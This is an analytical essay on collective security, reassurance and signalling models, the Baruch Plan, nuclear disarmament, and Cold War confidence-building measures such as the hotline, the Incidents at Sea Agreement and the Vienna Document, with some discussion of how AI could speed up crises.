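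Mearsheimer counted nine demanding requirements for collective security. Members must be able to tell the aggressor from the victim, although historians still argue about who started the First World War. They must be willing to act against their friends, but he could not imagine the United States using force against Britain or Israel, whatever the rest of the world decided. They must also share the burden fairly and respond quickly. The United States took more than six months to put together the coalition that freed Kuwait, and the prospect of help months after defeat will not do much to reassure a threatened state.

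He did defend the theory against one common complaint, that collective security works only when every state is peaceful and nobody needs it. He pointed out that its purpose is to deal with the occasional aggressor. He thought it could cope with two aggressive major powers at most, and might struggle even then.

Sharing the burden is difficult because of free-riding. Suppose 20 states would each gain 3 points from stopping an aggressor, but would have to give up 20 points in total to stop it. If they share this loss equally, each loses 1 point and comes out 2 points ahead. But a state that stays out while the other 19 act gains 3 points without losing any, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others.

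Nuclear weapons make this much worse. Suppose each state that joins also faces a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear strike, in which it would lose 100 points. A state that joins now loses 6 points on average and still gains only 3. It would prefer to stay out even if it were certain all the others would join, and the group would lose overall by acting. American Foreign Relations' *Collective Security* observes that large powers have never promised unconditionally to enforce a world organisation's commands. Their reluctance is easy to understand when the aggressor has nuclear weapons.

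Richard Betts, another political scientist, warned in 1992 that a collective security system that worked as designed could turn small wars into large ones, because every member would have to join in. Another worry is that collective security looks most promising when it is least needed. Lagon, in *The Illusions of Collective Security*, quotes Earl Ravenal's observation that enthusiasm for it follows great wars, when the winners briefly agree and have clearly labelled the losers as aggressors. The United States and China today have no such agreement and no common defeated enemy.

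Critics of collective security can overstate their case. Ruggie (1995), answering Mearsheimer, pointed out that American leaders after 1945 cared about building institutions as well as about the balance of power, and that realists consistently opposed them. The institutions he listed included NATO, which has lasted far longer than many realists expected. But NATO is an alliance, so its success is better evidence for collective defence than for collective security, which includes the rival in the system.

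### Collective security still relies on a threat

Collective security relies on deterrence, since a potential aggressor is supposed to hold back because it expects the other members to punish it. The threat comes from a group and protects every member that follows the rule against aggression, including states the others dislike.

Collective security is less credible when more members have to act, because a small drop in each member's willingness to join can make the joint threat fail. Suppose an aggressor would gain 10 points from a conquest and lose 50 if a coalition punished it. It holds back if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 20 per cent. If punishment requires five major powers, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all five join is about 33 per cent, which is enough to deter the aggressor. If each has a 70 per cent chance, the chance that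 all five join drops to about 17 per cent, and the aggressor attacks.

A collective threat could also help in the earlier game between two frightened states with vulnerable forces, where the threshold for striking first was 1/3. If other states were certain to impose a further loss of 10 points on whichever state struck first, the threshold would rise to 43 per cent. If the chance of their doing so were only 10 per cent, the threshold would barely rise, to about 34 per cent.

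Sanctions are also unlikely to deter a government that expects a nuclear strike within the hour. A threat large enough to deter it would probably have to be nuclear, and it would have to come from members willing to risk their own cities. Collective security could therefore replace national nuclear deterrence only if members made nuclear deterrence collective or if nuclear weapons were eliminated first.

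Collective security adds assurance to deterrence. The group promises to help each member as well as threatening to punish it, so members have less reason to fear their neighbours' weapons. That promise is valuable only if members believe it, which again raises Mearsheimer's question about trust.

### Could a council name an aggressor within hours?

The Security Council found a breach of the peace on the day North Korea invaded South Korea in 1950, and again on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. It could probably do the same if tanks crossed a border or missiles destroyed a city today. The crises that AI might cause or speed up are often less clear. For example, an American satellite's sensors might stop working, or an AI agent based in China might be found inside an American nuclear command network.

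The first difficulty is defining aggression. In 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted a definition that lists acts such as invasion, bombardment and blockade, and treats the first use of armed force as initial evidence of aggression. The definition does not bind the Security Council, and its drafters did not have software in mind. An AI agent that copies files from a command network has not obviously used armed force, even if the victim thinks the copying is preparation for a nuclear strike.

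Establishing who was responsible would take much longer than a day. It took weeks to explain the blinded satellites of 1975 and to discover the Medicare breach, even though nobody was trying to hide the truth. A government accused of aggression would control much of the evidence and might forge the rest, as Japan did in 1931.

Council members would also depend heavily on the accuser's intelligence. In February 2003 the American secretary of state told the council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. Most members were not persuaded, and they were right. After that, a council that received a secret American analysis of Chinese computer code, or a Chinese analysis of American code, would have good reason to take its time.

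A joint decision would be almost impossible if the accused state had a veto. Removing the veto would allow the vote to pass, but the Council would then have to enforce the decision against a nuclear power. Enforcement would also come far too late, because a coalition takes months to assemble, while a missile arrives in half an hour and automated forces may exchange dozens of attacks in less than a minute.

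In the time available, a council can at least demand that everyone stop fighting, without deciding who is to blame. On 22 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Security Council called for a ceasefire within 12 hours. It could act quickly because the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed on the text. Even so, the fighting continued, and two days later the United States put its nuclear forces on a higher state of alert. The Council had given both superpowers a respectable way to restrain their partners, but they still had to decide for themselves whether to do so.

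That is closer to a concert than to collective security. Mearsheimer argued that concerts depend on the balance of power and usually last only a few years. He thought the one successful example, the Concert of Europe, worked well only from 1815 to 1823. An American-Chinese understanding about AI could collapse in the same way if one side pulled ahead.

A council may have a better chance of identifying an attacker if observers collect evidence before the attack. The Australian officers in Korea had done so before the invasion, so the Council did not have to start from nothing. A neutral technical body with its own satellite-tracking sensors might do the same for an attack in space, at least when the weapon left a visible trail. It would be much less useful for cyber attacks, because no nuclear power would let outsiders keep records from its command network.

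### Security with an adversary

Some alternatives to deterrence require much less enforcement. In 1982 an international commission chaired by the Swedish politician Olof Palme published a report called *Common Security*. The commission's members included the former American secretary of state Cyrus Vance and Georgi Arbatov, a leading Soviet adviser on the United States. The commission argued that neither side could win a nuclear war, so neither could make itself safe by making the other less safe. It wanted common security to replace deterrence through armaments.

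One of their proposals was to remove short-range nuclear weapons from a zone extending 150 kilometres on each side of the border between the two blocs in Central Europe. Commanders whose nuclear weapons are near the front may have to use them early or lose them to advancing troops. Moving the weapons back gives both sides more time without requiring either to trust the other's intentions very far. The same reasoning would apply to automated weapons today. Keeping armed drones out of a disputed strait removes the chance that one will fire there by mistake.

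Common security is a principle about what states should aim for, while cooperative security is more specific about how to achieve it. Cooperative security grew out of late Cold War efforts to make surprise attack harder, based on the principle that each side accepts the other's right to defend its territory and both limit forces suited to attack. *A New Concept of Cooperative Security* (Carter, Perry and Steinbruner, 1992) proposed that the world's major military establishments cooperate in a single inclusive arrangement. Carter and Perry both later became American defence secretaries.

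The idea had its largest practical effect in the former Soviet Union, where the American-funded Nunn-Lugar programme helped Russia secure and dismantle weapons it could no longer afford to look after. According to Steinbruner's *Cooperative Security* (2019), an entry in the International Encyclopedia of Political Science, the United States spent about $1.8 billion between 1991 and 2007, and the two countries jointly deactivated roughly 2,500 missiles, bombers and other delivery systems. American and Russian specialists worked together at nearly all of Russia's permanent nuclear bases.

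That is an impressive result for former enemies, but it did not replace deterrence. Steinbruner, who had helped to invent the concept, acknowledged that both countries kept their old deterrent practices. The United States still had enough weapons on alert to devastate Russia and threaten its retaliatory forces. The programme also began when Russia was poor, wanted help and had weapons it did not need. China in 2026 is rich and expanding its arsenal, and it would see little reason to let American specialists into its missile bases.

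### When does a conciliatory act reassure?

To reassure a rival, a state has to do something that an aggressive state would not do. Suppose the rival is unsure whether the state is defensive or aggressive. A defensive state gains 5 points from being trusted, because the rival stops threatening it. An aggressive state gains 8 points, because the rival lowers its guard and becomes easier to attack. Each kind of state makes a gesture only if it loses fewer points by making the gesture than it gains from being trusted.

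| Gesture | Cost to a defensive state | Cost to an aggressive state | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a speech about peace | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Remove missiles that could hit the rival's capital in minutes | 3 | 12 | Only the defensive state |
| Scrap most nuclear weapons | 20 | 30 | Neither |

The speech is not evidence of peaceful intent, because an aggressor would give it too. Scrapping most of the arsenal would be convincing, but it is too dangerous for anyone to try. Removing the forward missiles is convincing because they are far more useful for starting a war than for retaliating, so an aggressor loses more by giving them up than a state that only wants to deter attack.

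In practice, removing the missiles would give the rival evidence that the other state was defensive, but would not prove it. For example, the rival might initially see a 40 per cent chance that the state was defensive. If a defensive state would remove the missiles 60 per cent of the time and an aggressive one 10 per cent of the time, their removal would raise the rival's estimate to 80 per cent.

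Promises about software are often more like the speech. A government could pledge that its AI will never search for the rival's submarines, and then easily do so in secret. Promises about visible hardware are more convincing. The nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn has suggested that the United States commit itself never to deploy missiles where they could reach Moscow or Beijing in a few minutes. Both rivals could see whether it kept that commitment.

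### Kydd's model of trust

The political scientist Andrew Kydd turned this reasoning into a game with two rounds. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a version in which two states choose at the same time whether to cooperate or compete. If both compete, each scores 0. A state that cooperates while the other competes scores −1. A benign state scores 2 when both cooperate and 1 when it competes while the other cooperates. For an aggressive state these two scores are reversed, so it always does better in a single round by competing.

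Each state knows its own type but not the other's. In a single round, a benign state should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to be benign. Adding a first round with different stakes can help. For example, if the stakes are half as large as in the second round, all first-round scores are halved.

Suppose each state begins with only a 1-in-3 chance of facing a benign one, and the two rounds have equal stakes. An aggressive state that pretends to be benign in the first round gives up 1 point on average. In return, it gets a 1-in-3 chance of exploiting a trusting rival for 2 points in the second round, which is worth about 0.67 points. Pretending therefore leaves it worse off, and would benefit it only if the first-round stakes were less than about two-thirds of the second-round stakes.

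A benign state that cooperates in the first round loses about 0.33 points on average in that round, but gains a 1-in-3 chance of mutual cooperation worth 2 points in the second round, so cooperating is worth the risk. This remains true until the first-round stakes are twice the second-round stakes. When the first-round stakes are between two-thirds of the second-round stakes and twice them, benign states cooperate and aggressive ones do not, so each state learns whether the other is benign or aggressive.

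Kydd concluded that benign states can always find suitable stakes, however little they trust each other at first. This is a strong answer to Rosato's view that the security dilemma almost always drives great powers to compete. But the range of suitable stakes can be very narrow. If each state initially sees a 1 in 10 chance that the other is benign, the first-round stakes must be between 20 and 25 per cent of those in the second round. Real governments cannot measure stakes that precisely, and they do not know exactly how little the other side trusts them.

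Yoder and Haynes tested the model by having 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play the game repeatedly for money. The basic mechanism worked. When the first-round stakes were lowest, benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves, compared with nearly 85 per cent when the stakes were highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

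Initial mistrust mattered much more than Kydd had expected, though. When players began with a 1-in-3 chance of facing a benign partner, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. The researchers had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. Students playing for a dollar are an imperfect substitute for presidents, but presidents would probably be no quicker to trust, since they risk far more.

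People also seem to learn more readily from hostile acts than from friendly ones. A survey experiment in *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022) found that Americans took other countries' aggressive actions as evidence of deep hostility but doubted the credibility of conciliatory ones. A government may therefore need to make several substantial concessions to undo the effect of one threatening move.

### Osgood's steps and Kennedy's test halt

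The American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a series of such gestures in 1962, in a strategy he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a new policy of reducing tension and takes a step large enough for the other to notice but too small to endanger its own security. It invites the other side to respond in whatever way it chooses. If the other side reciprocates, the next step is bigger. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) lists Osgood's ground rules, which include continuing the initiatives for a considerable time even without an immediate response. Osgood recommended answering aggression with a measured reply that would show firmness without ending the process.

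Osgood advised starting with small gestures, which conflicts a little with Kydd's model, in which a gesture that is too small gives the rival no information. Osgood's answer was to persist, because an aggressor might imitate one easy step but would find a long series of steps in different areas hard to fake.

President Kennedy's policy in 1963 looked much like this. On 10 June he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did the same. Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, recounts that the Soviet Union stopped jamming Western radio so that its citizens could hear the speech, and paused its testing. Within ten days the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and within a month and a half they completed a treaty banning all but underground tests. Each then announced cuts in military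 spending and in the production of nuclear material, without negotiating the details or checking compliance.

Bunn writes that Kennedy's initiative drew on Osgood's ideas. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he had not heard of GRIT until decades later and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. If Bundy was right, the events fit Osgood's theory but were not a deliberate test of it. The events also followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, which had frightened both sides and which Soviet concessions had helped to end.

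The exchange had slowed by autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought it slowed partly because it had worked too well: the Soviet Union began proposing its own steps, West Germany objected and an American election was approaching. Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, also by Bunn, argues that Etzioni overlooked further steps under President Johnson. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and took bombers off alert, and Moscow responded with similar cuts. Bunn calls these the fastest nuclear reductions ever.

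An earlier attempt at mutual restraint had failed. In March 1958 the Soviet Union offered to stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did too. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how the three countries hurried through many tests before the halt began seven months later. The halt lasted nearly three years, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. Neither side was sure it could detect cheating, and both faced pressure to resume. A halt to military AI development would raise even stronger doubts about cheating, because a training run is much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

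### Assurance before the crisis

None of these exchanges happened in minutes, and assurance would not work that quickly in an AI-accelerated crisis either, so its effect would have to come from steps taken earlier. Suppose a state with vulnerable forces would strike if it put the chance of an attack by its rival above 1 in 3. It then loses contact with a warning satellite, which it considers three times as likely to happen if the rival is about to attack as if it is not. If the state had already put the chance of attack at 30 per cent, its estimate would rise to 56 per cent and it would strike. If years of reassurance had lowered that initial estimate to 10 per cent, the same failure would raise it only to 25 per cent and the state would wait.

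Assurance is therefore most useful when enforcement is weakest, because it doesn't require states to vote, form a coalition or agree on who blinded the satellite. But it must still be credible when a crisis comes, and leaders may have changed by then. If a government withdrew missiles in 2026, that is evidence of its intentions at the time. Its rival may still fear what a later government would do with much better AI, especially if the balance of power is shifting quickly. Secure retaliatory forces are the best protection against that fear, so assurance works better alongside deterrence than as a replacement for it.

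### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology before a second country had mastered it. An American committee had recommended an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the most dangerous nuclear plants everywhere, leaving only safer activities to individual countries. If a country seized the plants on its territory, the seizure itself would warn everyone else long before that country could build a bomb.

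Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman to present the plan to the UN, added firm penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would destroy its own bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union proposed instead that all countries ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, before controls were in place, and that the veto remain. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement, the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union had its own bomb within three years.

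Each government had asked the other to take the dangerous step first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check for secret Soviet ones. In Kydd's terms, the first-round stakes were too high. The American bomb tests in the Pacific that July also did not help the negotiations.

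The quarrel over the veto probably mattered less than it seemed, because punishing the United States or the Soviet Union would have meant a major war with or without a veto. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the original American report, thought the talk of penalties did little except give Moscow a reason to refuse. A more gradual plan might still have failed, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945 and was unlikely to accept a permanent American lead in nuclear knowledge.

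An international authority for advanced AI would face the same argument about who goes first. The leading country would want inspections before it gave up its lead, and its rival would not want to freeze that lead in place. The authority would also lack the warning time that made the 1946 plan attractive. A country that seized a uranium plant would still have had to make the material and build a bomb, whereas one that seized a data centre holding a finished AI model could use the model the same day, or might already have a copy. Control would have to begin earlier, with the chips and large data centres needed for training, which are at least large enough to find.

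### Is deterrence itself the unacceptable risk?

Supporters of nuclear disarmament object that most of these proposals leave deterrence in place. They argue that deterrence works by threatening to kill enormous numbers of civilians and that it will eventually fail. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is about 37 per cent. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and never agreed to bear this risk, although the fallout and famine would reach them too. Many of them support the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021 and bans possessing the weapons or threatening to use them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

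On this view, AI strengthens the case for abolition. Better warning software or a slower launch procedure might cut the annual risk of nuclear war from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but the chance of avoiding one for a century would still be only about 61 per cent. Only removing the weapons would reduce the risk of launching them by mistake to zero.

Defenders of deterrence reply that abolishing nuclear weapons cannot remove the knowledge of how to build them. Schelling argued in 2009 that a world without nuclear weapons would contain a dozen or so countries with plans to rebuild them at short notice, and that every crisis between them would be a nuclear crisis. The first to rearm might win, so each would have a reason to hurry. A country that had hidden ten warheads would also gain far more power over disarmed rivals than over rivals with hundreds of their own. And if nuclear weapons have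 prevented even one war on the scale of the Second World War, giving them up could lead to tens of millions of deaths.

Supporters of disarmament argue convincingly that it would give leaders more time in a crisis. Rebuilding an arsenal would take weeks or months, so a false alarm would start work in a factory, and leaders would have time to discover the mistake. That would be much safer than a race between missiles already on alert. Their case is weaker on enforcement. Someone would have to stop a country caught rearming, perhaps by bombing its factories, so the rest of the world would again depend on a joint threat that the countries making it might not carry out.

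AI could make disarmament easier to verify, because software that finds mobile missiles could also help inspectors find hidden warheads and secret factories. But while the missiles still exist, the same software gives their owners a reason to build more of them, and no country is likely to disarm when it feels most exposed.

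## What did Cold War confidence-building measures achieve?

Unlike disarmament, confidence-building measures let rivals keep their weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas 2022) dates the term's entry into diplomacy to the Helsinki conference of 1975, but the practice is much older. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths 2010) points out that Britain and the United States exchanged lists of their ships on the Great Lakes before they agreed in 1817 to limit their warships there.

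### Four kinds of measure

| Kind | Example | Main cause of war it addresses | How it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Hotlines, launch notices | Accidental and inadvertent escalation | A government can explain an event before its rival reacts |
| Observation | Inspectors at military exercises | Preemptive attack | Each side can check whether the other is preparing to attack |
| Rules of conduct | A ban on mock attacks at sea | Accidental and inadvertent escalation | Leaders have fewer dangerous incidents to misread |
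| Limits on readiness or operations | A cap on very large exercises | Preemptive attack | A surprise attack takes longer to prepare |

In the earlier game of waiting and striking, the first three kinds of measure mostly lower a state's estimate of how likely its rival is to attack soon. Limits on readiness can also raise the probability of attack at which striking first looks better than waiting, because forces that are not ready gain less from surprise. None of the four kinds does much to stop preventive attacks, which do not stem from misunderstanding.

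### The hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to get from the American embassy in Moscow to Washington. That December, the United States gave an 18-country disarmament committee a detailed plan for a direct link between the two governments. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) recounts that progress there was slow, so the two governments negotiated directly with each other and signed an agreement in June 1963. The hotline carried text between teleprinters rather than speech, which gave leaders time to think and translators exact words to work from.

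The hotline's first serious test came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that morning, and the two sides exchanged about 20 messages over the next six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian one. American carriers launched aircraft to help, and the Soviet ships following the carriers could have taken the aircraft for a strike force heading for Egypt. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin where the aircraft were going and why.

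Two days later, on 10 June, Kosygin used the same link to threaten military action unless Israel stopped advancing into Syria. In response, Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast, where Soviet ships were sure to notice. A ceasefire took hold that day. So the hotline carried a deliberate threat as well as a message that cleared up a possible misunderstanding. An ambassador could have delivered either, but the 8 June message probably would not have arrived before the American aircraft appeared on Soviet radar.

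A hotline is more useful in the hours or days before a missile launch than after one. If a president has at most seven minutes to deliberate, there is hardly time to type a question, send it, have it translated and wait for an answer.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into an ocean-going one and began to challenge American ships around the world. Crews on both sides bumped rival ships, flew low over them and staged mock attacks. In 1967 Soviet and American warships collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The damage was slight, but Griffiths recounts that Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that American captains might be allowed to use their weapons. The Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, replied that it was not hard to imagine what might happen if warships started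 shooting when they collided. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making low passes by the American carrier *Essex* crashed into the sea, killing its whole crew.

In November 1970, Moscow accepted a U.S. proposal for talks, and naval officers then agreed on a text in only two nine-day sessions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972. It requires ships to keep clear of one another and bans them from simulating attacks or shining lights at the other side's bridge. Pilots must not perform aerobatics over ships. Each navy warns sailors and pilots three to five days before doing anything dangerous on the high seas, and crews have agreed signals to show what they are about to do. At American insistence, the agreement has no rules for encounters between submarines.

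Officers from the two navies also meet every year to review the incidents since their last meeting. John Lehman, the American navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, the harassment stopped. The Americans in turn changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers. Horowitz has proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military systems.

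### Fewer incidents, or better relations?

The most frequently quoted figure is a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) takes it from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. If one incident in 500 led to a serious crisis, a fall of that size would reduce the chance of at least one such crisis in a decade from about 86 per cent to about 55 per cent.

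The figure is only weak evidence that the agreement caused the fall, because much else changed between the two moments it compares. Washington and Moscow signed their first treaties limiting nuclear weapons in the same week as the naval agreement. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's summary of his work, the historian David Winkler attributed the earlier incidents partly to American involvement in Vietnam, which was ending. Governments also tend to sign such agreements after unusually bad years, so the number of incidents would probably have fallen anyway.

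The counts are also hard to reconcile. A review on the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea* page reports that Winkler lists just over 300 reportable incidents since 1972, including those with the Chinese navy. His book runs to 2016, by which time 40 incidents a year would have totaled about 1,760. Either incidents kept falling steeply or the two counts define an incident differently.

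Better evidence comes from periods when relations were bad. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposite sides. The United States raised its nuclear alert level, yet Pedrozo reports no serious incident between the two navies.

The agreement faced a longer test after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980 the Americans said Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules six times in eight days around the *Harlan County*, a ship watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the American navy considered postponing the annual meeting. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon lawyer talked officials out of it by arguing that the meeting was the place to complain about violations. The American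 delegation went to Moscow in May but refused the lavish social programme. This offended their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the procedure in the agreement. The commander of the Pacific Fleet remembered the message as "Cut it out" and said that the Soviets complied, according to the Naval Historical Foundation (2016).

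Much of this testimony comes from American officers who ran the agreement and had reason to think well of it. But a general improvement in relations cannot explain why harassment stopped in the autumn of 1983, one of the worst periods of the Cold War. According to an Air University review of Winkler's book, navies can even cooperate because of political tension, as well as in spite of it.

Rules cannot prevent an incident that both governments want. In February 1988, two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a legal right of passage, and two Soviet ships deliberately bumped them. Both sides were acting on orders from the top. But the captains could talk to each other throughout, so neither was likely to mistake the bumping for the start of a battle. The admirals discussed the incident frankly at their annual meeting four months later, and the governments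 settled the legal dispute in 1989.

### From Helsinki to Vienna

On land, states most feared that an army might use an exercise to assemble for a surprise attack. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce large exercises in Europe in advance. Two later agreements lowered the size threshold for announcing an exercise and added ways to check compliance.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna Document, from 1992 |
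|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before an exercise | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Size that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Size that requires observers | None; invitations are voluntary | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal | The same, plus visits to check data on forces |

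The Helsinki rules were easy to follow only in part. During the Polish crisis of 1981, the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise called Zapad-81 but left out the number of troops. The Stockholm rules let a state have inspectors on the ground within 36 hours of asking. American officers carried out the first such inspection near Minsk in August 1987.

The Vienna Document added a yearly exchange of information about forces and budgets. It also limits each state to one exercise of more than 40,000 troops in three years. A state that notices unusual military activity can demand an explanation within 48 hours. Together these rules make a surprise attack harder to disguise, because gathering an army without notice would already violate them.

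The effect of inspections is harder to separate from politics than the effect of the naval agreement. Soviet acceptance of inspections in 1986 was a sign that Mikhail Gorbachev was already changing Soviet policy, and within five years the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had dissolved. Inspections may have helped to convince Western governments that the change was real, but nobody can tell how nervous those governments would have been without them.

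The system did badly after relations soured. Russia held many "snap" exercises, which don't require 42 days' notice if the troops themselves get no warning. It announced 12,700 troops for the Zapad-2017 exercise, just under the level that requires observers, but several Western governments believed the true number was several times higher. SIPRI (2019), a Stockholm peace research institute, noted that debate about these measures still reflected the geography of the Cold War, when huge forces faced each other in Central Europe. It described Belarus, Moldova and Ukraine as a particularly vulnerable area and judged that more local measures had had only limited success.

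In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia why its troops were massing on Ukraine's border. Russia did not answer by the 48-hour deadline and invaded less than two weeks after the request. It later stopped supplying the yearly data the document requires.

Ukraine's request for an explanation was still worth making. Suppose other governments put the chance of invasion at 30 per cent. If a state preparing to attack would refuse to explain itself 70 per cent of the time, and a peaceful one 10 per cent of the time, a refusal would raise their estimate to 75 per cent. Better warning can help the victim prepare and its friends organise. Warning could not stop this war, because Russia did not invade out of a mistaken fear that Ukraine was about to attack.

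### Centres for routine messages

A hotline connects leaders in an emergency, but most of the information that prevents false alarms is routine. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, where translators and technical experts exchange notices required by treaties.

A May 1988 agreement requires the most important of these notices. At least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, each side must give the planned date, launch area and impact area. If bad weather delays the launch, the notice remains valid for four days. A 1989 agreement also requires 14 days' notice of one major heavy-bomber exercise each year.

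Suppose that during a crisis, officers detect a missile launch and estimate a 10 per cent chance that it is part of an attack rather than a test. If the other side sends notices for 95 per cent of its tests and would send a false notice for 20 per cent of attacks, a matching notice lowers the chance of attack to about 2 per cent.

But without notice, the chance rises to 64 per cent. When notices are usually sent, forgetting one causes alarm, so sending them reliably matters more than making them detailed. In practice, officers would also ask why anyone would start a nuclear war with one missile, as Petrov did when his warning system showed five.

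The notice also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

That scare encouraged the two countries to attempt something more ambitious. In 2000 they agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their early-warning systems around the clock. It never opened, because the two sides disagreed about missile defence and could not agree who would pay or be liable for accidents. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries have lasted, while broad and intrusive ones have tended to fail.

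The 1988 agreement is their best example. They found no reported disruption since it took effect, and Russia said it kept sending notices after it stopped implementing New START in 2023, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. In November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it had warned Washington about 30 minutes earlier. That was much less than the agreement's 24 hours, and the launch was an attack, not a test, but Moscow evidently still wanted to keep the Americans from misreading it.

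### When nobody answers

Critics argue that confidence-building works only between states that get on well enough not to need it. The Soviet-American naval meetings of the early 1980s are good evidence against this, but the American experience with China supports it.

The United States and China set up a presidential hotline in 1998 and signed a maritime safety agreement that required little beyond regular meetings. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days after their emergency landing. Griffiths finds no sign that the agreement helped to prevent the collision or resolve the dispute. The two countries added a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. Under its rules, each side should give 48 hours' notice of a call except in an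 emergency.

In August 2022, after a senior American politician visited Taiwan, China cut off military contacts with the United States. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon the following February, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused, even though military channels were meant for that kind of crisis. Senior contacts resumed only after Presidents Biden and Xi met that November.

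Alberque and colleagues give two explanations for the unanswered calls. The Communist Party wants political control over any direct communication with the United States, so an officer cannot just answer a call. According to the American defence department, China also uses military contact as a reward and withholds it as a punishment. A further reason is that American ships and aircraft might come more often if encounters near China's coast became safer. A state that wants a rival to stay away may prefer to keep the risk, as in Schelling's threats that leave something to chance. The Soviet Union had less reason to keep encounters risky in 1972, because its own navy wanted to sail freely near other countries' coasts.

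Pedrozo, who worked on the 1998 maritime agreement, used this difference to argue against copying the Soviet-American rules. China claims a right to restrict foreign military activity up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, and the United States rejects the claim. Much of the harassment also came from fishing boats and law-enforcement vessels, which a deal between navies would not cover. In 2009, for example, two Chinese cargo ships stopped directly in front of the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*. His argument that the Chinese navy was too weak to treat as an equal is less convincing today.

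The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015. But the rules are not binding, and China has refused to apply them in parts of the South China Sea where it claims sovereignty, which are the waters where a collision is most likely.

A country may fail to use a hotline even after a genuine mistake. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before crashing. The two countries have had a military hotline since 1971, but India did not use it to warn Pakistan, and admitted the accident only two days later. Their missile notification agreement does not cover cruise missiles. Some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was deliberate.

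Confidence-building measures can also give cover to an attacker. In early 2022 Russia and Belarus announced a joint exercise that would end on 20 February. The Russian troops stayed, and four days later some of them crossed from Belarus towards Kyiv. A government that had believed the announcement would have been worse off than one that had heard nothing. This is a good reason to judge an announced exercise partly by what the troops bring, such as field hospitals and blood supplies.

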